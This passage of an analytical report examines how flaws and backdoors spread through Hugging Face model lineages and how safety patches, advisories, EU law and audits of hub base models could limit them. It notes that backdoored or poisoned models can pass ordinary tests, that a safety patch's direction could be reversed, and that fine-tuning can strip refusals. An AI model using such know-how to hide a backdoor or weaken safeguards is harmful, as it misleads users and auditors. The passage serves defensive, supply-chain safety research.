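| Version | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Answering harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
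|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Instruct model | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| Fine-tunes, unpatched | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| with SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 |
| with RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| with Safety Direction Adapter | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |

All three methods more than restored the lost resistance to harmful requests. However, SafetyLock made the models answer far fewer harmless requests and lose most of their remaining knowledge score. RESTA had almost no side effects. The new adapter improved safety the most but made the models somewhat less helpful. None of the methods restored the general ability lost in fine-tuning.

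Three of the eight models scored lower overall with the new adapter than without it, which the averages don't show. One of the eight, the pretrained Llama 3.2 1B, is an ancestor of the Instruct model rather than a fine-tune of it. Without that model, the average safety loss before patching falls from 4.9 points to 3.1.

The patch's side effects were clearer in larger models, whose knowledge scores are more informative. For four relatives of Qwen3.5-27B, the patch raised resistance to harmful requests by 5.6 points but lowered scores on harmless requests by 7.6 points and on knowledge and reasoning by 2.5. For four relatives of Llama 3.1 8B, it raised resistance by 1.3 points and lowered scores on harmless requests by 4.4.

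All these differences are rough. Three AI judges decided whether each answer was a refusal, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of the answers. Using one judge's verdicts instead of the majority's could turn a safety gain into a loss. The researchers also built the patch with other prompts from the same 15 tests they used to evaluate it, so it may do worse on unfamiliar requests.

Other methods require different people to act:

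- *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a brief round of training on one carefully chosen example fully restored safety without reducing performance on the fine-tuned task. Somebody has to run this training on every derivative.
- *TRACE* (2026) asks the base model's developer to prepare a patch in advance. The developer repeatedly simulates a user's fine-tuning, including on harmful data, and trains the patch to restore refusals after each round. Users would then apply the finished patch to their own fine-tunes.
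- *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) leaves the weights alone and adds a short learned prefix to everything the model reads, so whoever runs the model has to include it.
- *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) adds a direction to a small part of the fine-tuned model that is related to safety, again without training.

These methods are most useful when a model has generally stopped refusing harmful requests. They might not remove a backdoor inherited from the base model, because a patch that reacts to harmful requests may do nothing when the trigger is an innocent phrase. *Safety at One Shot* tested poisoned models, but they were poisoned through fine-tuning. People who removed refusals on purpose have no reason to restore them. *Safety Direction Adapter* also warns that anyone could reverse the direction of its patch to weaken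 a model's safety.

### Warning the people who maintain derivatives

Hugging Face could use the base_model tags to find a repaired model's recorded descendants and notify their maintainers. The base model's developer would have to declare the repair and describe the fault, and each maintainer would still have to act on the notice. Developers can now name a successor in the model card's new_version field, which adds a link to the old model's page, but someone who copied the model a year ago may never return to that page.

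Missing tags and abandoned accounts would limit such a system, and too many notices would also be a problem. In *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026), programmers complained that the volume of security alerts made it hard to pick out the real threats. Because the tag doesn't specify a revision, many notices would go to people whose models never had the fault.

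Security advisories for models already exist, mainly for dangerous files. Hugging Face displays results from outside scanners, including Protect AI's Insights DB. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* reports that this database listed 16,977 models in January 2026. Its categories cover code that runs when someone opens a file, unsafe operations while the model runs, and backdoors built into a model's architecture. They don't cover a backdoor that exists only in the weights, or a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests.

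Public warnings have not stopped people from using the listed models. The same study found 3,757 of them, or 22.1%, in the code of at least one public GitHub project. They also had 419 recorded fine-tunes and appeared in more than 1,200 demonstration apps. The researchers found no checks of a model's origin or file safety in the recurring patterns of code that loads these models. Some projects may have added a model before the database listed it, but they had not removed it since.

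A more useful advisory would include the affected revisions, a test for the fault, the repaired version and, where possible, a weight difference that maintainers can apply. Someone would still have to test each derivative, because fine-tuning might have removed the fault already or made the repair ineffective.

Hugging Face can also put a warning on a model's page or remove the model. Removal leaves existing copies in place and can make repair harder, because maintainers may lose access to the faulty weights they need to calculate a weight difference. A prominent warning, with the old files still available on request, would avoid that problem.

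### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which include most large language models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who counts as a provider. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

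According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a person who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original figure is unknown, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives a substitute threshold of a third of $10^{23}$ calculations, or a third of $10^{25}$ for models that pose a systemic risk. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that even above the threshold, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

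Hardly any derivative comes close to using a third of its base model's training compute. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for every token, so training a model with eight billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ calculations, a third of which is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. Fine-tuning all of its weights on 100 million tokens takes about $4.8 \times 10^{18}$, or 1/50,000 of that third. Quantizing or merging involves no training.

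The original developer remains responsible for its own model, and Orrick notes that changes the developer makes later count as part of the same model's lifecycle. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. But the law presumes systemic risk only when training takes more than $10^{25}$ calculations, about 14 times as many as the eight-billion-weight model needs, and people mostly modify small models. The guidelines do not oblige a base model's developer to repair other people's derivatives.

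CMS's *General-purpose AI models* points out that companies that use a derivative in a product can have separate duties as providers of an AI system. Those duties depend on what the product does. A hospital supplier may therefore have a legal reason to check whether its base model has a known fault, while a volunteer who uploads a fine-tune of the same model usually has none.

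## Whether concentration helps or harms safety

When most derivatives descend from a few base models, a flaw in one base model can reach many derivatives. A repair can in principle reach them too, but flaws spread more easily because copying a model passes them on automatically, while someone has to apply a repair to each copy.

### A simple model of reach

Suppose each derivative of a flawed model keeps the flaw with probability $h$, and each derivative of a repaired model takes up the repair with probability $a$. (This $a$ has nothing to do with the starting attractiveness in Price's rule.) A model $d$ steps from the root has the flaw only if the flaw survived every step, and gets the repair only if every maintainer along the way adopted it. If the steps are independent, the chances are

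$$h^d \quad \text{and} \quad a^d.$$

Take $h = 0.8$ and $a = 0.2$ as an illustration. In the data from Horwitz and colleagues, 55% of language models are one step from their root. If the rest are two steps away, the flaw reaches

$$0.55 \times 0.8 + 0.45 \times 0.8^2 \approx 73\%$$

of derivatives. The same sum with 0.2 gives about 13% for the repair. Some of that 13% had already lost the flaw during fine-tuning. If losing the flaw and taking up the repair are independent, about 63% of derivatives still have the flaw after everyone willing to act has acted.

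| $h$ | $a$ | Flaw reaches | Repair reaches | Still flawed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 93% | 3% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 73% | 13% | 63% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 73% | 39% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 73% | 73% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 39% | 13% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 39% | 39% | 22% |

The gap between flaw and repair closes only when $a$ equals $h$. Even then, the repair misses some of the derivatives that need it. With both at 0.8, for instance, 19% remain flawed.

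A value of 0.8 for $h$ is plausible for a planted backdoor, because backdoors survived adapter training well and full fine-tuning unevenly. The 0.2 for $a$ is a guess, because nobody seems to have measured how many maintainers adopt a repair to their base model's weights.

The difference grows quickly with depth. The flaw is four times as likely as the repair to reach a model one step from the root, 16 times as likely at two steps and about 1,000 times at five. Over 5% of language models are at least five steps from the root, but this hardly changes the totals. If 5% of derivatives were at five steps and the other 40% at four, the totals would still be 62% for the flaw and 11% for the repair.

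Assuming that steps are independent probably underestimates how often flaws survive in long branches, because a backdoor that has survived one round of fine-tuning is likely to be durable. Suppose half of all flaws always survive and the other half survive each step with probability 0.6. The average survival probability for the first step is still 0.8, but after five steps 54% of flaws remain, compared with 33% if every flaw had the same $h$.

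Maintainers of distant descendants can also add the root's weight difference directly, without waiting for the models in between. If 20% of maintainers did this at every depth, the repair would reach 20% of derivatives instead of 13%. The overall improvement is small, but at five steps the repair would reach one model in five instead of about one in 3,000.

### Average harm and the size of the worst case

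Neither $h$ nor $a$ depends on how many derivatives a model has, so concentration by itself doesn't change the average harm. Suppose each root has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, independently of the others. If all derivatives descend from one root, there is a 10% chance that 73% of them are flawed. If they descend from ten roots of equal size, there is a 65% chance that at least one root is flawed, but each flawed root affects only 7.3% of derivatives. The expected share of flawed derivatives is 7.3% in both cases.

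The spread around that average is what changes. If $s_i$ is root $i$'s share of all derivatives, $p$ is the chance of a flaw and $r$ is its reach, the variance of the flawed share is

$$p(1-p)\,r^2 \sum_i s_i^2.$$

Concentration therefore replaces frequent small failures with rare large ones. To show that it also raises or lowers the average, we need a reason why hubs differ from other models. Hubs might get more testing, which would lower $p$, or attract more attackers, which would raise it. More people might also hear about a repair to a hub, which would raise $a$.

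### Epidemics on networks with hubs

A well-known result about epidemics seems to suggest that hubs are dangerous in themselves. It comes from Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, three years before Vespignani and his co-authors published the weighted attachment model. In their epidemic model, infected nodes infect their healthy neighbours at one rate and recover at another. The ratio of the two rates, $\lambda$, has to exceed a threshold for the infection to persist:

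$$\lambda_c = \frac{\langle k \rangle}{\langle k^2 \rangle},$$

where $\langle k \rangle$ is the average number of links per node and $\langle k^2 \rangle$ is the average of its square. In a power-law network with an exponent between 2 and 3, $\langle k^2 \rangle$ grows without limit as the network grows. The threshold therefore falls towards zero, and even a weakly infectious virus can survive.

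Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied why computer viruses lasted so long. In records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000, typical lifetimes ranged from about six to 14 months, although antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks. They concluded that a virus's lifetime depended more on how people used protective measures than on how soon a remedy existed. Similarly, how long a flaw lasts in a model's derivatives probably depends more on how people apply repairs than on how soon a repair exists.

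The threshold result itself doesn't apply to model lineages, because it depends on reinfection. A hub can catch the virus from any of its many neighbours and pass it back to those that have recovered. On Hugging Face, a flaw passes from parent to child once, when a developer copies the model, and never from child to parent.

*Epidemic threshold in directed networks* (Li, Wang and Van Mieghem, 2013) gives a bound that quantifies the difference. The threshold is at least $1/\Lambda$, where $\Lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 wherever one node can infect another. If lineage links worked in both directions, the hub with 34,050 children in Hugging Face's base model explorer would alone make $\Lambda$ at least $\sqrt{34{,}050} \approx 185$, so the bound would be at most about 0.005.

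With one-way links and no cycles, $\Lambda$ is zero. If the models are listed in order of creation, every 1 in the table lies on the same side of the diagonal, and the only eigenvalue of such a matrix is zero. The bound on the threshold is then infinite, so no infection could persist at any infection rate.

That isn't reassuring, because flawed models don't recover by themselves the way infected nodes do in the epidemic model. A flaw can stay in every existing copy indefinitely, even if it never spreads to a new one.

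### Descendants and merges

Since flaws travel only downwards, what matters is how many descendants a model has and how far away they are. If $n_d$ is the number of descendants at depth $d$, a flaw reaches on average

$$\sum_d n_d\,h^d$$

of them. For the Granite 3.1 root, the 18 direct children alone would suggest that a flaw with $h = 0.8$ reaches about 14 models. Counting all 146 descendants gives somewhere between 56 and 96, depending on how the 128 more distant ones divide among the later generations.

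The largest connected component in the graph from Wei and colleagues greatly overstates how far a flaw can spread, because models don't inherit flaws from their derivatives. A flaw in BERT can reach a merge descended from both BERT and Qwen, and the models made from that merge, but it can't reach Qwen itself.

Merges do open paths between families in that downward direction, and they widen the gap between the chance of inheriting a flaw and the chance of inheriting its repair. Suppose a merge combines two fine-tunes of the same flawed root, and a merge with at least one flawed parent is itself flawed with probability 0.8. The flaw then reaches the merge with probability $0.8 \times (1 - 0.2^2) \approx 77\%$, compared with 64% for an ordinary grandchild. A full repair requires both parents to be repaired and someone to redo the merge, so its probability is $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$ instead of 4%. Merging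 can dilute a flaw that only one parent has, so the 77% is an upper estimate.

Only about 2% of the derivatives in Wei and colleagues' graph are merges, so they have little effect on the totals. They may matter more to users, since Horwitz and colleagues found that merged language models had 30% more influence, measured by their descendants' downloads, than unmerged siblings.

### Protecting the hubs first

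The epidemic theory's results on prevention also carry over. In *Immunization of complex networks* (2002), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani compared immunising random nodes with immunising the best-connected nodes first. On simulated networks grown by Barabási and Albert's rule, random immunisation reduced the infection slowly and could not eliminate it without covering almost the whole network. Starting with the best-connected nodes eliminated it once about 16% of all nodes were immunised. On a network whose nodes all had similar numbers of links, both methods needed to immunise about 38%.

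They also tested a map of part of the Internet, with 6,313 nodes. Immunising a random quarter of the nodes cut infections by less than half, while immunising only the best-connected nodes, a very small share of the total, stopped the infection from persisting. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of the field, likewise finds that random immunisation does too little to raise the threshold.

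In these models, immunising a hub also helps its existing neighbours, because once they recover, the hub can't reinfect them. Repairing a base model, however, doesn't fix the copies people have already made. The immunisation idea is therefore mainly an argument for checking likely hubs before release, when every future derivative still depends on the files being tested.

Checking models at random would be wasteful for much the same reason as in the epidemic model. About 91% of models in the lineage graph probably have no derivatives, so a tester who picked at random would mostly test those.

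### Derivatives that don't exist yet

Under the assumptions above, repairing a hub leaves 63% of its existing derivatives flawed, but new ones start without the flaw if their developers copy the repaired files. The benefit of a late repair therefore depends on how many derivatives are still to come, which depends on why people choose the hub.

If preferential attachment lasts, many of a hub's derivatives will be made after a repair. In the 2004 model with $\delta = 1$, a hub's derivatives multiply by about $3^{0.75} \approx 2.3$ while the network triples, as Hugging Face roughly did between August 2024 and February 2026. If the hub were repaired just before such growth, about 56% of its derivatives at the end would be newer than the repair. If all of those started from the repaired files, the flawed share would fall from 63% to 28%, even if no more old copies were fixed.

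If base models age, the repair has to come quickly. Suppose a model's rate of new derivatives halves every three months, which is again only an illustration:

| Months from release to repair | Share of derivatives still to come | Final flawed share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 13% |
| 3 | 50% | 31% |
| 6 | 25% | 47% |
| 12 | 6% | 59% |

These are the best cases under both theories, because a newcomer who starts from an old fine-tune instead of the repaired root can still inherit the flaw.

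Ageing also means that newcomers move to the next release, so the developer has to carry the repair into that release. The new model may not inherit the repair automatically, since Qwen3, for example, has no recorded link to Qwen2. If the developer trains the new model from scratch, it loses both the repair and any backdoor that existed only in the old weights. A backdoor that came from poisoned web pages can return if the developer uses the same pages again. The developer therefore needs to remove the cause from the training data and test every later release for the same fault.

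The safety advice therefore depends on why derivatives concentrate on a few models. Long-term maintenance of old models matters more if popular models keep attracting derivatives, while quick repairs and thorough checks of each new release matter more if models lose their appeal as they age. Evidence from Hugging Face suggests that newer and better models take the lead but old leaders decline slowly, so developers need to do both.

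The slow decline is a particular problem with Llama, which Meta apparently no longer updates. Newcomers keep adopting it, but Meta may never publish a fix. Another organisation could publish one in a separate repository, but newcomers would have to find it and choose it over the familiar original.

### The case against uniformity

A common argument against relying on one system compares that reliance to planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that uniformity can do harm even when no such disaster occurs. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

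A small example shows the effect. Suppose one candidate is outstanding and the many others are ordinary. A firm's own evaluator ranks the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. Otherwise, the candidate ends up far down the list. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the outstanding candidate 80% of the time. If both use their own evaluators, one of them hires the candidate unless both evaluators fail, which is $1 - 0.4^2 = 84\%$ of the time. Yet each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. Against a rival that uses the algorithm, a firm gets the outstanding candidate 40% of the time if it also uses the algorithm and 36% if it uses its own evaluator.

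Developers who choose base models may be in a similar position. Each picks the best model available, and together they lose the protection that comes from making different mistakes. But the size of the loss depends on how their decisions interact. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in another hiring model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

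Evidence is also mixed on whether shared components cause shared failures. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) compared how often several systems all fail the same person with how often their separate error rates would predict this. Systems trained on exactly the same data usually had more failures in common than systems trained on different samples from the same source.

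Sharing a base model had less predictable effects. In image tests, models trained from scratch failed together more often than models built on a common base, though Bommasani and colleagues had expected the opposite. In language tests, freezing the whole base produced the most shared failures. But a method that kept 99.92% of the base's weights unchanged produced about as many shared failures as full fine-tuning, so the proportion of shared weights does not reliably predict the risk of shared failure.

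### How much independence another base provides

Switching to a different base model removes only some of the shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, when two models on a Hugging Face leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. The study's estimates imply that, other things equal, this rate is about 54% for two models from the same company with the same architecture and 40% for two that share neither. Changing both company and architecture removes only about a third of the agreement above chance.

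The same study simulated job markets in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. When all firms used one model, 75% of applicants got no interviews. When 20 firms used different models, about 20% still got none, although independent random choices would have excluded only 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. Using more than one model reduced exclusion the most, and whether the models came from one company or several mattered much less.

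Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question this kind of measurement in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Even independent models will fail together more often if some questions are harder than others. When the researchers allowed for difficulty, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But if all the models in a study share a weakness, the questions that expose it will also look difficult. The researchers could not tell whether hard questions or shared weaknesses explained the agreement in one of their main datasets.

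A backup model doesn't help when it fails on the same input as the main model, whether they fail because they share a base or because the question is hard. The reason matters when choosing a fix, because switching to another base can't make a hard question easier.

Forecasting studies suggest that the gain from diversity can be very small. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents built on one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and the group was slightly less accurate than a single agent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By the usual formula, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, three such models are equivalent to 1.1 to 1.2 independent ones. The two studies measured errors differently, so their correlations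 aren't directly comparable.

Diversity should help more against flaws specific to particular weights. A backdoor planted in one company's finished model doesn't appear in another company's separately trained model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that models from one pretraining run had almost exactly the same safety weaknesses (a correlation of 0.984). The correlation was 0.811 for separate runs on the same data and 0.779 for runs on different data. Poisoned web pages are harder to guard against this way, because several companies may collect the same ones.

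### Scrutiny of many small bases

The main objection to diversity is that testers can't examine thousands of base models properly. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that sharing good components spreads their cost over many users, and that improving them has wide benefits. The same applies to testing. The top six models in Hugging Face's base model explorer were the parents of 39% of all models with a recorded parent, so six thorough audits could have covered the parents of all those models. If Wei and colleagues' roughly 32,000 roots had equal numbers of derivatives, six audits would cover the roots of 0.02% of derivatives.

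Small bases would also be harder to audit. Horwitz and colleagues report that over 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documentation and fewer than 15% report their accuracy.

Suppose an audit finds 80% of serious flaws and the developer fixes them before release. An audited hub is then safer than an unaudited small base unless the hub was more than five times as likely to have a serious flaw before the audit. Attackers have more reason to target a hub, but most flaws are accidental, so a factor of five seems high for flaws in general.

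The argument is weaker for backdoors. Poisoned models can behave normally on ordinary tests, so an audit may find far fewer than 80% of them. If it finds 20%, a hub that was only 1.25 times as likely as the small base to have a backdoor is just as risky after the audit. Popularity also doesn't guarantee an audit, because thousands of developers can build on a model while each assumes that someone else has checked it.

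### Where to spend the effort

A few competing hubs would keep most of the benefits of both concentration and dispersion. With five equally popular bases, five audits cover the source of every derivative, and a flaw in one base affects at most a fifth of them. Spreading the derivatives evenly over 1,000 bases would lower that share to 0.1% but require 200 times as many audits. Five bases protect against a common failure only if they come from separate training runs, so five sizes of one model trained on the same data would be a weaker safeguard than they appear.

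Auditing base models before release gives the best coverage for the effort, because a few dozen of them account for most fine-tunes. But it is hard to predict which models will become hubs. A company's record and a model's size help, but a list of last year's hubs would not have included a newcomer like FLUX.1-dev. Testers could start with small models from the leading companies and add any new model whose derivatives multiply unusually fast in its first weeks.

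Large re-uploaders such as Unsloth deserve a separate check, because an audit of Alibaba's original files doesn't cover the copies that developers download. This check can take much less work than a full audit. Software can compare the weights of an unquantized copy with the original and report any difference. If the copy is quantized and the uploader has published the settings, a tester can repeat the conversion and compare the results.

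Hardly any quantized models have derivatives, so a flaw introduced during quantization rarely spreads to other models, though it can affect everyone who runs that copy. Testers should therefore start with the ready-to-fine-tune copies if they want to protect later derivatives, or with the most downloaded quantizations if they want to protect users.
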